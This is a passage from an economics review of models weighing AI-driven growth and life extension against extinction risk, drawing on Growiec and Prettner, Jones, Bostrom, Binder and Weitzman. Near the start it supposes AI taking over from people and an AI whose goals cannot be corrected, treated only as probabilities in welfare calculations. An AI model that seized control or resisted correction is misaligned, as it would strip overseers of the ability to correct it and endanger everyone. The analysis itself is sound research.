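- p₄ is the chance that its goals are initially good but cannot be corrected when circumstances change.

The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each of the four components is 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for them and give only illustrative values.

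They argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their planner therefore chooses between growth of 1.75% a year with people in charge and growth of 5% to 40% with AI in charge. Their list of scenarios also includes a middle course, in which people keep control of a powerful AI and growth rises moderately, but the calculations leave it out. If that course were available, the planner would tolerate less risk from a takeover, because it would gain less from one.

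The table shows the extinction risk the planner accepts in exchange for growth of 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%. The last column gives the immediate risk recalculated using Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

| γ | Highest immediate extinction risk accepted | Earliest certain extinction accepted | Highest immediate risk with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
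| 0.7 | any below 100% | 20 years after takeover | any below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 8% |

At γ = 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the first two results are nearly equivalent. With a discount rate of 3%, everything more than 196 years from now makes up about 0.28% of the value of a steady future, so losing it for certain is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything today. Discounting also makes the planner more tolerant of delayed danger, so she would accept a 1.2% chance that an AI whose goals could not be corrected killed everyone after 50 years.

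The planner is least tolerant of a risk that grows with the economy. If the annual risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, extinction is eventually certain, and a planner with γ of 1.5 or more refuses at every growth rate tested. If the annual risk levels off, she accepts a ceiling of about 0.009% a year, compared with 1.7% for a planner with γ = 1.

These very low tolerances result more from where extinction is placed on the utility scale than from γ. Growiec and Prettner give death the same utility as consumption at subsistence level. Their published figures match a present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which would mean that an average American could subsist on roughly a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption when γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 when γ = 2. If it is instead worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, the planner with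 γ = 1.5 accepts a 16% risk rather than 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that greater risk aversion sharply lowers the acceptable risk still holds, but their claim that a realistic planner would insist on almost complete safety is much weaker.

They also report that a more patient planner accepts more immediate risk because she values later gains more. This is true for γ = 1, where lowering the discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the cutoff from 34% to 69%. For γ = 1.5, however, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% reduces the cutoff from 0.28% to 0.08%. With bounded utility, patience eventually makes the planner more cautious, as in Jones's model without longer lives.

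Another difficulty with these models is that γ measures both aversion to gambles and how strongly people prefer steady consumption to low consumption now and high consumption later. Someone might be cautious about extinction and still be happy to wait for great wealth, but a single number cannot represent both attitudes. Growiec and Prettner suggest that future work should use a utility function that separates them.

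They also doubt that the decision would reflect the population's attitudes. A few political leaders or company executives would probably make it, and these people may be unusually willing to take risks or may feel forced to by competition. Jones (2025), in lecture slides, also wonders whether entrepreneurs behave as if γ were 1. According to the last column of the table, leaders with γ = 1 would accept a 59% risk on behalf of a public with γ = 1.5, whose cutoff was 16%.

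### What to spend on reducing the risk

Even if society is going to develop the AI anyway, reducing the risk of extinction can still be worthwhile. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption a planner with γ = 1 would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk completely. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5%. With growth of 30% a year, that loss would leave people only about seven years behind where they would have been.

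Growiec and Prettner compare such figures with the small sums now spent on AI safety and conclude that the underinvestment is "colossal". But their planner pays for guaranteed safety, which no one can provide. The right amount to spend depends on how much the money reduces the risk, and their calculation does not estimate that.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers how effectively spending reduces the risk. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP. He thinks the risk from AI over the next decade or two could be at least as large. The comparison is only suggestive, and Jones says there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

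His other starting point is the value of life. Someone who values her life at $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it is 5% or 6% of income a year, provided the money removes the whole risk.

In the model, society spends a share of its income for T years, after which the extinction risk either materialises or disappears. If spending is x, the remaining risk is

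δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money could remove, and α measures how quickly spending works. Jones sets γ = 2, discounts by 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. He uses the following baseline values and ranges:

| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
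| Share of the risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the risk is settled | 10 | 5–20 |

At the baseline, Jones found that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at over $310 billion a year.

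These recommendations look too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. Lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 to someone who values her life at $10 million. The model seems to count only one of the ten years of lost consumption. Counting all ten makes the best level of spending zero at the baseline and in more than three-quarters of the simulations.

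Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, with the other baseline values unchanged and the full cost counted. At a risk of 5%, which Jones gives as a median answer in a survey of AI researchers, society should spend about 8% of GDP a year for ten years. If people today also value the welfare of one future generation, equal in size to their own but with twice as much life ahead of each member, society should spend about 2.7% of GDP even at a 1% risk. Large spending is therefore easy to defend for someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, but not for most of the 0% to 2% range that Jones examined.

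Volatility preference has little influence on how much to spend on AI safety, which depends almost entirely on the value of life and the effectiveness of safety work. At a 5% risk, lowering aversion to spread in consumption from γ = 2 to γ = 0 (neutrality) while keeping the same value of life raises the best level of spending from about 8% of GDP to 11%. Aversion reduces spending because giving up consumption hurts more as people become poorer.

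A single planner can also count benefits that competing companies would ignore. Jones told Gilson that AI laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each expects the others to continue if it slows down, and may think itself safer than its rivals, so none slows down even if all would be better off doing so. Jones suggests international agreements like those on nuclear weapons, and a tax on the processors used for AI to fund safety research. His model cannot show whether either would work, because it contains only one decision-maker.

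### Extinction risk and impatience

Believing that extinction is likely may make people less willing to invest in the future. In Growiec and Prettner's model of discounting, people face an annual risk m of dying individually and an annual risk M that everyone dies. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of next year's consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M), because she can enjoy it only if she survives both risks.

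If a family keeps a constant size and values its descendants' consumption as highly as its own, births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so the multiplier is just 1 − M. If M is 1%, the family gives consumption 50 years from now only 61% of the weight of consumption today, even with no other reason to be impatient.

An intermediate case considers the survival of a person's genes. A child carries only half of each parent's genome, so births only partly replace the genes lost through deaths. Individual mortality therefore also causes some impatience, but extinction risk still counts in full.

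Growiec and Prettner call the result a paradox. If people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they discount the future more and have less reason to make long-term investments, including in preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would reduce the risk, since they would then also expect a longer future.

The exception is broad, because the purpose of such measures is to reduce the risk. But it favours large reductions over small ones. Suppose life is equally good every year and people discount by 1% a year for other reasons. The future is then worth 1/(0.01 + M) years of life at today's quality. If M rises from 1% to 10%, the value of eliminating it rises from 50 years to about 91, but the value of reducing it by a tenth of a percentage point falls from 2.6 years to about one month, because the remaining danger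 would probably end the future soon anyway.

These models describe what consistent people would do in theory, and the effect could be hard to detect in actual behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, so adding a percentage point for the risk of extinction would change their choices very little. Governments and investors often use rates of a few per cent, so the same addition would affect their choices much more.

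## Models of longer lives, delay and learning

Jones's planner accepted a much larger risk of extinction when AI also halved mortality. The society's original choice didn't include this benefit, because going without the technology was assumed to be safe. It isn't safe for individuals, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone alive now will die within a century. If a technology could prevent some of these deaths, refusing it would mean more deaths, and so would each year of delay. Society therefore has to decide when to go ahead as well as whether to.

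In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) studies this decision for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and that he thinks could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. His models use a person-affecting view, measuring outcomes by how long and how well people alive today will live.

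### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model has two options, launching immediately or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

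(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The cutoff is therefore 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff would be 33%, or 67% if it also made each year twice as good.

This calculation is risk-neutral in years of life. Bostrom later applies the CRRA function to a person's total years of life, so that ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. He uses γ = 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life. The table shows how different values of γ affect the choice between a certain 40 years of life and a gamble that might kill everyone at once, with no discounting of future years.

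| γ for years of life | Highest risk accepted to live 80 years | Highest risk accepted to live 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 30% |
| 1 or more | none | none |

The last row follows because immediate death leaves zero years of life, which has a utility of minus infinity once γ reaches 1.

Bostrom's values of γ are not directly comparable with Jones's, because Bostrom's γ describes how quickly extra years of life lose value, while Jones's describes how quickly extra consumption does. The same person could have γ = 2 for consumption and γ = 0.26 for years of life, so Bostrom's lower number does not mean he assumes that people are more willing to take risks.

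A γ of 0.26 may still be too low for this purpose. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with $10,000 added. Someone with γ = 0.26 would accept a 40% risk of immediate death for the same prize, which most people would probably refuse too. In the right-hand column of the table, the cutoff falls from 93% to 30% as γ rises from 0.26 to 0.9.

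### How long to wait for safety research

A patient might postpone surgery if surgeons were getting better at it. Bostrom's second model lets the risk fall as safety research advances, while people go on dying from other causes. If the initial risk is p₀ and falls by a constant proportion each year, the risk from launching at time t is

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

where r is the continuous rate of progress (0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year). Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. With no discounting and γ = 0, Bostrom's solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

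p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

He sets m₀ at 2.5% a year. With 10% annual progress, p* is then about 19%. Society should launch immediately if the risk is below that level, and otherwise wait until it falls to that level.

The table gives Bostrom's best delays for 10% annual progress. Each column after the second adds one assumption to the column before it, except the last, which gives the risk that remains if society launches after the delay in the fifth column.

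| Initial risk | Life-years only | With a 3% discount rate | Life also twice as good after launch | Also γ = 0.26 | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | none | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years | 18% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years | 21% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years | 22% |

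Discounting makes people more patient here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries of life that a successful launch would add. The prospect of a better life after launch makes them less patient, but only up to a point. With 10% progress and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately at a risk above 34%, because waiting would improve the odds of ever reaching it.

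The speed of safety research matters more than any of these. If the risk falls by 50% a year, a society with an initial risk of 50% should wait between three and four years under every set of assumptions in the table, and with γ = 0.26 it launches at a risk of about 4%. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the same society should launch immediately when it counts undiscounted life-years, because research is too slow to justify the deaths that occur during a delay. It would wait 29 years with a 3% discount rate, and 4.4 years under the last set of assumptions, launching at a risk of 48%. Long delays require a high initial risk and slow but useful research. For an initial risk of 95% and 1% progress, for example, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of 31 years, but his published table lists 14.3.

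Volatility preference has a modest effect at the values of γ he considers. With 10% progress, raising γ from 0 to 0.26 lowers the risk at launch from about 25% to 21% for a society that starts at 50%. Raising γ to 1 would lengthen the delay from 6.7 to about 13 years and lower the risk at launch to about 13%.

When γ is above 0, people may also fail to keep to the plan. A society that starts at a risk of 50% plans to launch when the risk falls to 21%. If people then consider only their remaining years, they are in nearly the same position as a society that starts at 20%. The best delay for that society is about a year, so they will want to postpone. With γ = 1 they would postpone every time, because on any launch date an immediate death leaves them no further years. This does not happen when γ = 0, because p* stays the same however long they have already waited.

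A more serious weakness is the assumption of a constant death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan but overstates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people are far from old age. The 170,000 daily deaths come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Using 0.75% for m₀ lowers p* from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay then rises from eight months to roughly ten years, even allowing for the ageing of people alive now. Bostrom's conclusion that delays should usually be modest therefore depends heavily on a simplification that favours early launch.

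By the same formula, people with different life expectancies would disagree about the launch date. With 10% progress, someone with ten years left to live should favour launching at any risk below 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that policies giving priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, because sick, old and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He thinks the opposite view, that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life, comes from confusing length of life with the poor health that usually accompanies old age.

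### A short pause once the system exists

Safety research may not proceed at a steady pace. Before anyone has built the system, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it to help with their work, but they will solve the easiest problems first. In one version of Bostrom's phased model, the risk falls at an annual rate of

- 70% for the first 0.3 years after the system exists,
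- 25% for the following year,
- 5% for the next five years, and
- 2% after that.

The best pauses below assume that the system is ready now, γ = 0.26 and the discount rate is 3%. The remaining risks follow from the rates above.

| Risk when the system is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
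| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Many of the pauses end exactly when research slows down. If we ignore the small effect of γ, another year of work at 25% progress is worth the delay as long as the risk is above about 12%, but at 5% progress the risk must be above about 37%. The society that starts at 50% risk has reached 26% by the time progress slows to 5%, so it launches.

Bostrom also lets society speed up work on the system. Suppose the system would normally arrive in ten years and the 50% risk would fall by 5% a year until then. The best plan is then to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching it 8.7 years before it would otherwise have appeared. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Launching this early carries a 26% risk, compared with 16% if society built the system on the normal schedule and then paused for the same 1.3 years. The case for hurrying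 depends on the deaths that an earlier launch would prevent, so it is also weaker if 0.75% of people die each year instead of 2.5%.

Medical progress from other sources would mean fewer deaths during a pause. If death rates fell to 0.07% a year as soon as the system existed, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if the discount rate were also 1.5%. If near-superintelligent AI instead doubled the death rate, perhaps by making biological weapons easier to produce, the best pause for an 80% risk would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years. Bostrom treats these as variations and does not estimate how likely they are. A full comparison would include the chance that ordinary research extends life during the pause.

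He avoids recommending a policy because real pauses could go wrong. Developers might move to less cautious countries, a government might exempt its military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, shorter than most of the pauses his model favours when the risk is 20% or more. Longer pauses would need agreement between companies or governments, such as a verified suspension of large training runs in the United States and China.

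### Objections to maximising years of life

Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his models can also stand for the expected share of people who die. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would defend the second option. Bostrom has replied that the model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

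That reply gives a reason to treat the two cases differently, but it offers little reassurance. In the second case some people survive and can have descendants, so anyone who cares about later generations has a reason to consider it less bad. Jones's models have the same problem.

Another objection is that counting years of life leaves out other things people want. Commenting on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit mentions wanting one's children to be happy, wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that AI might help people understand the world. He leaves the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not yet written.

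In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question as absurd and not name a figure like 20% or even 1%. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. In the online discussion, Bostrom says that one can analyse a patient's options while leaving the decision to the patient. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the objection to imposing the risk on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

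The most important omission is future people. Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism, now leaves them out. Haggstrom also thinks that stating the restriction does not excuse publishing this half of the analysis first. Bostrom says he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. He adds that governments act more as if they care about current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live.

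Even slight concern for future generations changes the result considerably. In the model with undiscounted life-years, an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress, self-interested people would launch after 9.4 years at a risk of 19%, with a life expectancy of about 910 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

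### When only humanity's survival counts

Damon Binder applies similar reasoning to humanity as a whole in a model published in 2021. He distinguishes state risk, which people face as long as they remain in a vulnerable situation, from transition risk, which they face once, when leaving it. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are state risks that superintelligence might end, while launching superintelligence is a transition risk.

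Let h be the annual state risk of extinction and P(t) the chance that a launch at time t succeeds. Humanity's overall chance of survival is greatest when society launches at the point where

P′(t) / P(t) = h

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in the chance of success from waiting slightly longer, and the right-hand side is the chance of being destroyed during the wait. If the launch risk falls at a constant rate r, the rule is to launch when it reaches

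p* = h / (h + r)

With a state risk of 0.1% a year and r = 0.1, society should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%. A government that believed its own country faced a 1% annual risk of destruction would be willing to launch at a risk of about 9%.

Bostrom's rule has almost the same form, with individual deaths in place of extinction. His threshold is 19% and Binder's is 1% because about 2.5% of people die each year in Bostrom's model, whereas humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk in Binder's. They therefore disagree mainly about which deaths count, not about attitudes to risk. Volatility preference plays no part in Binder's model, which has only two final outcomes, survival and extinction.

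Whether faster economic growth is dangerous also depends on whether the risk is a state risk or a transition risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", in which it can build technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve long-run survival even if it raised near-term risk. He later developed the argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

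If the dangerous period lasted 100 years with a state risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk would be 18%. If technology advanced twice as fast and humanity passed through the period in 50 years, the total would be 9.5%. The faster pace would still reduce the total if it raised the annual risk to 0.3%, and would increase it only if the annual risk more than doubled.

Transition risks do not shrink in this way. If humanity must make ten inventions that each carry a 2% risk of extinction, the total risk is 18% however quickly it makes them. If rushing raises each risk to 3%, the total is 26%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's result is therefore a good argument against stagnating while dangerous technologies already exist, but a much weaker one for rushing towards a technology that is dangerous mainly when it is introduced.

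A second part of their argument is that when γ for consumption is above 1, people value safety more relative to further consumption as they become richer, as in Jones's model. Growth can therefore lead a volatility-averse society to spend a rising share of its income on safety. Growth helps in this way only if the society acts on its preferences and money can reduce the danger.

### Why a risk-neutral society might wait

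Even someone who is indifferent to volatility can have a good reason to delay. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible choice has a hidden drawback when better information is on the way. Preserving a wilderness leaves people free to build on it later, once they know more about its value, but building on it cannot be undone. The benefit of being able to act on the new information is called option value.

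Suppose people expect 100 years of life at today's quality, worth one unit a year. A technology will double the quality of every year if it is safe, and will kill everyone immediately if it is not. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and ten years of research would reveal whether it is. The last column uses the risk function r(p) = p².

| Policy | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value | REU |
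|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adopt now | 200 | 0 | 160 | 128 |
| Wait ten years, then adopt whatever the research finds | 190 | 10 | 154 | 125 |
| Wait ten years, then adopt only if it is safe | 190 | 100 | 172 | 158 |

A risk-neutral society should wait, although adopting now is far better than never adopting. Waiting for research that doesn't affect the decision only loses ten years of benefits. If the research detects only half of dangerous technologies, waiting has an expected value of 163 and is still the best policy, but it isn't if the research detects fewer than a third. The society should be willing to wait up to 25 years for a perfect answer.

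Volatility aversion strengthens the case for waiting, raising its advantage over adopting now from 12 units to about 30, but waiting is better even without it. A company that pauses to test a new system, as some AI companies have done, may want a higher expected value, so the pause alone is not evidence that it is averse to risk.

Waiting can also be irreversible, which limits its option value and bears on Bostrom's argument. People who die during a pause never receive the benefit, and the pause might become permanent. In the example, adopting now is better if there is more than a one-in-six chance that society would never lift the pause.

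### Gradual adoption and learning by doing

In a 2023 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, different sectors of the economy can adopt a new technology at different times. The technology makes the sectors that adopt it more productive, but it might turn out to be harmful, in which case some of those sectors may be unable to stop using it. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

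For example, suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 8%, and after twenty years to 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is to adopt slowly at first, then faster as confidence grows.

They also conclude that a technology that offers faster growth should be adopted more slowly if the possible damage is proportional to the gain in productivity. More of its benefits come in later years, when society will know more about its dangers, so there is less reason to take the early risks. Private firms adopt too quickly when they do not bear all of the damage. Applying the same rule to every sector would help, but generally would not produce the best pattern of adoption.

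The economist Joshua Gans replied in 2024 that this depends on how people learn. If they discover harms mainly by using the technology, delaying adoption delays that discovery, and adopting sooner may be better. His argument is strongest when society can reverse adoption.

Suppose instead that, in the example, a dangerous technology would wipe out the value of the first ten years but kill no one, and that society could then abandon it. Adopting now would have an expected value of 178, compared with 172 for waiting. If people could learn nothing without using the technology, the value of waiting would fall to 170, making the case for early adoption slightly stronger.

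Gans's argument is convincing for harms such as biased decisions or fraud, which appear early and which regulators can correct. It cannot apply directly to extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from it. A limited trial might still help if small failures gave warning of large ones. Suppose the society in the example tried the technology in a tenth of the economy for ten years, losing that tenth's output if the technology proved dangerous, and learned as much as it would from research. The trial would have an expected value of 172.6, slightly better than waiting. This assumes that the harm stays within the trial and that a technology that is safe on a small scale is also safe on a large one, and both assumptions are doubtful for a highly capable AI.

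In Bostrom's most elaborate model, society learns about the risk by testing the system before launch. At first, it treats risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely. It runs a test each time safety research has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. Such a test can identify a terrible system, but it can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

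Society then does better with a policy that responds to the results than with a fixed launch date. In the version above, where the system is ready now, tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. If research continues at 10% a year instead of 5% during the third phase, tests shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15% to 17%, because society launches sooner when the results are good. Tests raise expected utility by 3.6% in the first case and 3.0% in the second. These gains are small partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather uninformative tests. They also depend on decision-makers being willing to delay a launch when a system fails a test.

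## Climate economics and the problem of fat tails

Climate change builds up over decades and probably would not kill everyone, unlike the failure of the society's technology. Economists still discuss it in similar terms, because cutting emissions has a fairly predictable cost now and prevents damage that could be mild or catastrophic. Many therefore compare cutting emissions to buying insurance.

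Suppose warming has a 5% chance of reducing consumption by 30%, and society can remove the risk by giving up 2% of consumption. The expected loss is 1.5%, so a risk-neutral society would decline. A society with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (γ) of 1 would also decline, because removing the risk is worth 1.8% of consumption to it. With γ = 2, removing the risk is worth 2.1%, so society would pay. Homeowners buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though insurers collect more on average than they pay out.

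This example has a known probability and a survivable worst case. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that real climate policy has neither, and that this can matter more than the discount rate.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Pooling 22 studies, he estimated about a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C and about a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − f) degrees, where f is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming, so the same increase in f adds more warming when sensitivity is already high. He added 0.067 to f for greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and other natural stores. That raises a sensitivity of 3°C to 3.6°C, but it raises 7°C to 11.5°C.

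He settled on a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain". They now look high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in 2021 that sensitivity, without those extra releases, is very likely between 2°C and 5°C. But his theorem does not depend on them. It has four steps:

1. Let c be consumption about two centuries from now, with today's level equal to 1, and let y be its logarithm. Suppose y has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s.
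2. If people know s, a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth b × exp(−γμ + γ²s²/2) units today, where b is the discount for time. This is finite.
3. In fact, people must estimate s from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the values that s might have turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, in which the probability of a very low y falls only as a power of its distance from the mean.
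4. The value of an extra unit of consumption is e^(−γy), which rises exponentially as y falls. It rises faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of the guaranteed unit is infinite.

The table compares two distributions of log consumption: a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and a Student-t with four degrees of freedom, which has fat ones. Both are centred on today's consumption and have a standard deviation of 1. With γ = 2, the relevant part of utility is −1/c, so each tenfold fall in consumption makes the loss ten times larger.

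| Consumption falls by at least | Size of 1/c | Chance, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Chance × 1/c, thin | Chance × 1/c, fat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 in 485,000 | 1 in 700 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion | 1 in 3,250 | almost 0 | 0.31 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 1 in 6 × 10^19 | 1 in 10,000 | almost 0 | 1.0 |

Ignoring losses above 99% would cause almost no error with the thin tail. With the fat tail, the products in the last column eventually grow without limit, so any cutoff would leave out most of the total.

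The theorem holds for any γ above zero, but only in the sense that the first tiny amount of guaranteed consumption has an infinite price. Total willingness to pay approaches 100% of consumption only when γ is above 1. When γ = 1, expected utility is the average of y, which is the same for both distributions, so society would pay nothing to replace either with a guarantee of today's consumption.

Weitzman also thinks the theorem reduces the need to assume a separate aversion to unknown probabilities, because an ordinary expected utility maximiser already fears a distribution whose spread she has to estimate.

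### A finite value for survival

An infinite expected loss gives little practical guidance. Halving the chance of an infinite loss leaves it infinite, and the remedies may have fat tails too, as Weitzman says of nuclear power and geoengineering. He therefore assumed that people die if consumption falls to some low level D, and gave death a utility of zero:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − D^(1−γ)) / (1−γ), if c is above D

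He set D using a parameter λ, the value of survival measured in units of current consumption. When γ = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ).

If λ = 6, this formula becomes 7 − 1/c for γ = 2 and 6.5 − 1/(2c²) for γ = 3, the same functions that produce the society's risk cutoffs. Unlimited caution about climate change and the finite cutoffs in Jones's models of AI therefore come from the same family of utility functions, with different values placed on survival.

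The next table uses γ = 2. The middle columns show the share of consumption that society would give up to replace each distribution above with a guarantee of today's consumption.

| λ | Consumption at which people die | Payment to remove a 0.5% risk of extinction | Payment to remove the thin-tailed uncertainty | Payment to remove the fat-tailed uncertainty | Extinction risk accepted for a tenfold rise in consumption |
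|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% of today's | 3% | 35% | 30% | 13% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 39% | 45% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 39% | 56% | 0.09% |
| no limit | zero | 100% | 39% | 100% | none |

The 83% is Weitzman's own example. He took λ = 100 as a rough value for one person's life and used 1,000 to illustrate how much more civilisation might be worth. But the figure of 100 compares a person's whole remaining life with one year's consumption. If that person has 40 years left and pays in each of them, the figure falls to 2.5. A value near 1,000 then requires judging extinction to be hundreds of times worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

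Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) that unbounded marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility is bounded, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail, and a thin tail can justify spending more on cutting emissions than a fat one. In the first row of the table, for example, consumption falls by more than 63% with a probability of 16% under the thin tail and 12% under the fat one. If any consumption below 14% of today's level counts as death, the fat tail's more extreme outcomes are no worse than death, so the thin tail justifies more spending because its large losses are more frequent.

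Another way to avoid the infinity is to treat death as a separate outcome, as Jones does. Martin and Pindyck write in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that most climate models count only lost consumption. They cite Antony Millner's 2013 work on welfare frameworks that include death.

William Nordhaus, who developed DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate, accepted that the choice of distribution matters. But he concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet.

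One of those conditions concerns how quickly damage rises with temperature. Climate models usually multiply consumption by 1/(1 + aT²), where T is the warming and a is a small constant. If a = 0.004, warming of 2.5°C reduces consumption by 2.4%, 10°C by 29% and 20°C by 62%. With γ = 2, the loss of utility quadruples each time the warming doubles. Weitzman's rough probabilities fall fivefold between 10°C and 20°C. If they kept falling fivefold with each doubling, the expected loss would be finite with γ = 2 but infinite with γ = 3.

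Weitzman preferred to multiply consumption by exp(−aT²), which raises the loss at 20°C of warming to 80% of consumption and makes the expected loss infinite for γ = 2 as well. The two formulas give almost the same results at the temperatures for which economists have evidence. He admitted he could not prove his was better, and said nobody could disprove it.

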